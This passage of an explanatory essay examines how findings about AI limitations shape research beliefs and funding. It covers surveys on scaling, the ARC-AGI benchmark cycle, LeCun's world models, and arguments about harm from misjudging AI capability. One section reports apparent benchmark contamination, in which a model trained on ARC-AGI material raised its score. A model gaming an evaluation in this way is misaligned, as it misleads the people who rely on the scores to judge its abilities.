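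The record gives much less reason for a low prior on open-ended work. Suppose a forecaster gives a 35% probability that producing publishable AI research without human help is a lasting limit. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with stronger models, including Claude Fable 5. Five years leaves time for many model generations, so even a temporary limit might have a 0.7 probability of surviving the next one. If that probability is 0.95 for a lasting limit, another rejection would raise the forecaster's probability only to 42%. Four equally informative rejections, from four successive generations, would raise it to 65%. One clearly good paper from an agent working without help would lower it from 35% to about 8%.

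## How limitation findings shape beliefs and research priorities

Researchers who expect a limitation to last have a reason to work on a different method, and funders who share that view have a reason to pay for the work. Researchers who expect a fix soon may do better to help with it or wait. Their choices also depend on what they think their colleagues believe, because colleagues review their papers and grant applications.

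### What researchers believed about scaling

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. One statement was that scaling up "established existing techniques" with the computing power and data that could exist this century would be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, but on average respondents predicted that 47% would, the largest gap in the survey.

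Part of the gap may come from the way the survey recorded predictions. Respondents chose one of five bands, such as 40–60%, and the analysis counted each band as its midpoint. People with no idea may have picked the middle band, which would pull the average toward 50%. But respondents also underestimated support for two rival views by at least 12 points each. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. Picking the middle band would have made those predictions about right, so researchers do seem to have overestimated their field's support for scaling.

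Michael and colleagues worry that a young researcher might avoid an important topic after misjudging what others in the field believe. More than 72% of respondents thought the field focused too much on scaling, and 74% thought private firms had too much influence over its direction. A field can keep following a plan that most of its members doubt if each of them assumes the others support it. But companies had their own reasons to scale up models and would probably have done so regardless of what academics thought their peers believed.

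The sample was small and unrepresentative. Although 480 people completed the survey, the analysis included only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. In this sample, 73% worked in academia, and 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a panel report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025), along with a survey of 475 people. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to van der Weij's summary on the forum LessWrong, the sample was 67% academic and 19% corporate, and 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

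Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported a stronger result. It presented the question as one about scaling up LLMs, but the question covered all current approaches. Anyone who doubts that scaling all of them will be enough should also doubt that scaling LLMs alone will be. But "dead end" doesn't follow from "unlikely", because a method can be an essential part of AGI without being enough by itself.

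Both surveys asked whether scaling existing methods would be *enough*, so someone could say no and still expect rapid progress from new methods. Developers introduced reasoning training after the 2022 survey, so the 83% who rejected the statement may have been right even though LLMs improved enormously. Neither survey shows what researchers think after the mathematical results of 2026.

### A failure becomes a benchmark: ARC-AGI

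A limitation finding affects research more directly once somebody turns it into a benchmark. Developers then have a score to raise and can train models on similar tasks until the models succeed or a harder benchmark replaces the old one. The ARC-AGI benchmarks have gone through this cycle three times.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. His test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 colored cells. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, usually about three, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

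The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best score rose to 53.5%, achieved by systems that trained briefly on each new puzzle's examples before answering. LLMs that had only learned to predict text did badly, however large they were. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, with the breakthrough, and states that models without reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. Developers therefore overcame the limit by training the same kind of model in a new way, after scaling up text prediction had failed to do so.

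*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced harder puzzles in response to this progress, which take people about 300 seconds. At the launch, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that the benchmark exposed gaps that "scaling up" doesn't automatically close (quoted in Willison, 2025). A third version followed a year later.

| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
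| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% in the 2020 contest | 53.5% in the 2024 contest |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 0% for LLMs without reasoning, single digits for reasoning models | 24% in the 2025 contest, 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1% for every frontier model tested | 99.9% in September 2026, 100% by December |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores with their model releases during 2025. This gave the companies a reason to train for the benchmark. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a company could do so without seeing the private puzzles. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model then trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most of the private puzzles would resemble ones the model had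 already trained on.

The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers. In its reasoning, the model correctly matched the numbers to ARC-AGI's colors, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colors. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much this training raised its score.

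ARC-AGI-3 uses simple games instead of puzzles. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule for each level:

$$\text{score}=\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

The human action count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%, so an AI can finish a level and still score low. But the foundation planned to stop agents at five times the human count, and an agent that finished a level just within that limit would score 4%. Scores between 0% and 0.37% at launch therefore suggest that models were finishing very few levels.

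Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. There was no sign of this in the spring, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

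The foundation had expected AI to need more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It worked out each game's rules and wrote them in its own compact notation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without, while Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard setup with 81.2%.

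The foundation doesn't consider Astra AGI. It said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still "firmly within the realm of science fiction". Astra's results undercut the claim about efficient adaptation, at least in small games, but don't test the one about innovation.

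A skeptic could object that the target keeps moving, and the foundation openly defines it as whatever gap remains between AI and people. This is a sensible way to direct research, but a low score on a new version is weak evidence that AI is stuck. The designers look for tasks that people can do and AI can't, so scores will start low as long as they can find such tasks. A forecaster learns more from how long scores stay low, which fell from about five years for the first version to six months for the third.

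### Repairing LLMs or funding something else

This history can support opposite research plans. Developers kept overcoming failures by improving LLMs, so researchers could reasonably respond to the next failure in the same way. But scaling text prediction never solved even the first set of puzzles, and the breakthrough needed a new idea, which is a reason to fund the search for others.

Yann LeCun thinks LLMs are useful but will not lead to human-level intelligence, because text teaches them too little about the physical world, so he chose to look for an alternative. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013. He left at the end of 2025 to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It is developing world models, which learn largely from video and other sensor data to predict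 what will happen next. In LeCun's preferred design, the model predicts an abstract summary of the next scene instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. It can also compare the likely results of different actions before choosing one.

One of his arguments against LLMs is that small errors add up, as they would over the hundreds of moves in a Tower of Hanoi solution. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, a 5,000-token answer would be right only 0.7% of the time. The argument assumes that models can't recover from errors, but reasoning models often do. Chollet and colleagues quote an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 went back partway through a puzzle to check whether its solution might break a constraint. The long proofs of 2026 would also be very hard to explain if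 models could never correct their errors.

In a 2022 podcast, LeCun also said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a far larger GPT would never learn it. Later models answered such questions easily.

LeCun's critics can point to many similar cases, including multiplication, planning, contest proofs and ARC-AGI, where developers got past the limits by giving LLMs tools or training them differently. That record is strong, but most of it comes from tasks with checkable answers, while LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world. Its strength also depends on what counts as the same approach. People now treat reasoning training as part of the LLM approach because it worked, and they might do the same with a world model that somebody successfully attached to an LLM. The two sides could settle more of their disagreement by agreeing in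 advance on a task, such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, and on which kinds of system would count as a win for each.

A funder doesn't need to know who is right. Suppose that overcoming some limit would be worth $100 billion to society, and a funder has $100 million to spend. Companies already spend heavily on improving LLMs, so the extra money might raise their chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points. Suppose also that LLMs have a 20% chance of never overcoming the limit, and that the money would give an alternative a 5% chance of working in that case. The expected benefits are

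$$\begin{aligned}\text{Improving LLMs:}&\quad 0.0005\times\$100\text{ billion}=\$50\text{ million}\\ \text{The alternative:}&\quad 0.2\times0.05\times\$100\text{ billion}=\$1\text{ billion}\end{aligned}$$

The alternative has only a 1% chance of being both necessary and successful, yet its expected benefit is ten times its cost. If the funder thought LLMs had just a 2% chance of failing, the expected benefit would still cover the cost. Someone confident that LeCun is wrong could therefore reasonably want somebody to fund his work.

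These numbers are invented, and the 5% is the weakest of them. Many unpopular ideas have almost no chance of working, and a funder can't use the calculation to identify them. Inexpensive early results can help. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper award in the 2025 ARC Prize, has only 7 million parameters but scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for far less than a cent each. When they combined it with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Methods this cheap could be valuable even if LLMs overcome every limit, and the calculation leaves out that benefit.

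The estimate also applies better to the first $100 million than to later funding. LeCun's company already has about ten times that, so another $100 million would probably do more for a promising idea with almost no funding. Small prizes can also help such ideas. The 2026 ARC Prize awarded nearly $1 million, and Faisal reports that it attracted 708 papers and that all the winning solutions are open source.

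### Two arguments about harm

Bowman argues that understating what models can do also makes it harder to prevent harm to people outside the field. Suppose a company screens job applicants with a model that is useful to managers but biased against some applicants. A researcher tells the managers that the model doesn't understand language. They can see that it finds the kind of résumé they want, so they stop trusting the researcher and ignore the next warning, that the model discriminates. Bowman thinks this is especially likely when the people who operate a system aren't the ones it harms. He gives no documented case of managers reacting this way, but the danger is plausible.

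His other argument is that governments and researchers need time to prepare for more capable AI, and they are unlikely to start if experts keep telling them that the technology doesn't work. He expected better language models to disrupt education, medicine and law, and to make mass surveillance and misinformation campaigns more effective. He also took seriously the possibility that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe. He wrote this before ChatGPT, and forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI, which makes his argument stronger.

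In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue, by contrast, that scholars and policymakers, including many critics of AI, too readily assume that AI products work. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition program after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

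Raji and colleagues selected 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, drawing on a database of more than 800. Some products were built for an impossible task, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down after deployment or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. The collection shows that institutions have used broken products on people who had little power to object. It can't show how often AI products fail, since the team selected only failures, and nearly all of it predates today's LLMs.

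Assuming that a product works can also distort efforts to make it fair. Raji and colleagues note that audits of hiring tools focus on whether the tool selects members of protected groups at 80% or more of the rate for others, and rarely mention whether it can identify good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would usually pass such an audit. They argue that a product that doesn't work shouldn't be on the market, so nobody needs to weigh its benefits against its harms.

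The two papers disagree most sharply about future risks. Raji and colleagues call the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature", arguing that AI has to work before it can work too well. Bowman wants people to prepare before it works that well. LLMs now plainly do work in mathematics and programming, so this part of Raji and colleagues' case is much weaker than it was. A capable system can also be unreliable. An agent that can operate software for hours, for example, could do a lot of damage by misunderstanding one instruction.

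They also imply different assumptions about a system that nobody has tested, and which assumption is better depends on the decision. A benefits agency choosing fraud-detection software should assume that the software doesn't work until the seller shows that it does. A security team planning its defenses should assume that attackers can get more out of a model than the team's own tests have shown.

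Both arguments support measuring how well a particular product does a particular job. An agency could run fraud-detection software on old cases whose outcomes it knows and count the false accusations. This test would have been a good way to catch a system like MIDAS before it accused anyone. It also avoids the loss of credibility that Bowman fears, because an official can check a false accusation rate against the agency's records, but not a claim that the software lacks understanding. Raji and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines on AI in medical software as a rare policy that already strongly emphasizes performance.

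Regulators have limited time and money, so working on broken products can still leave them less of both to prepare for more capable ones. This trade-off is smaller for an agency that already has records of past cases, because testing a product on them costs little compared with the harm from thousands of false accusations.
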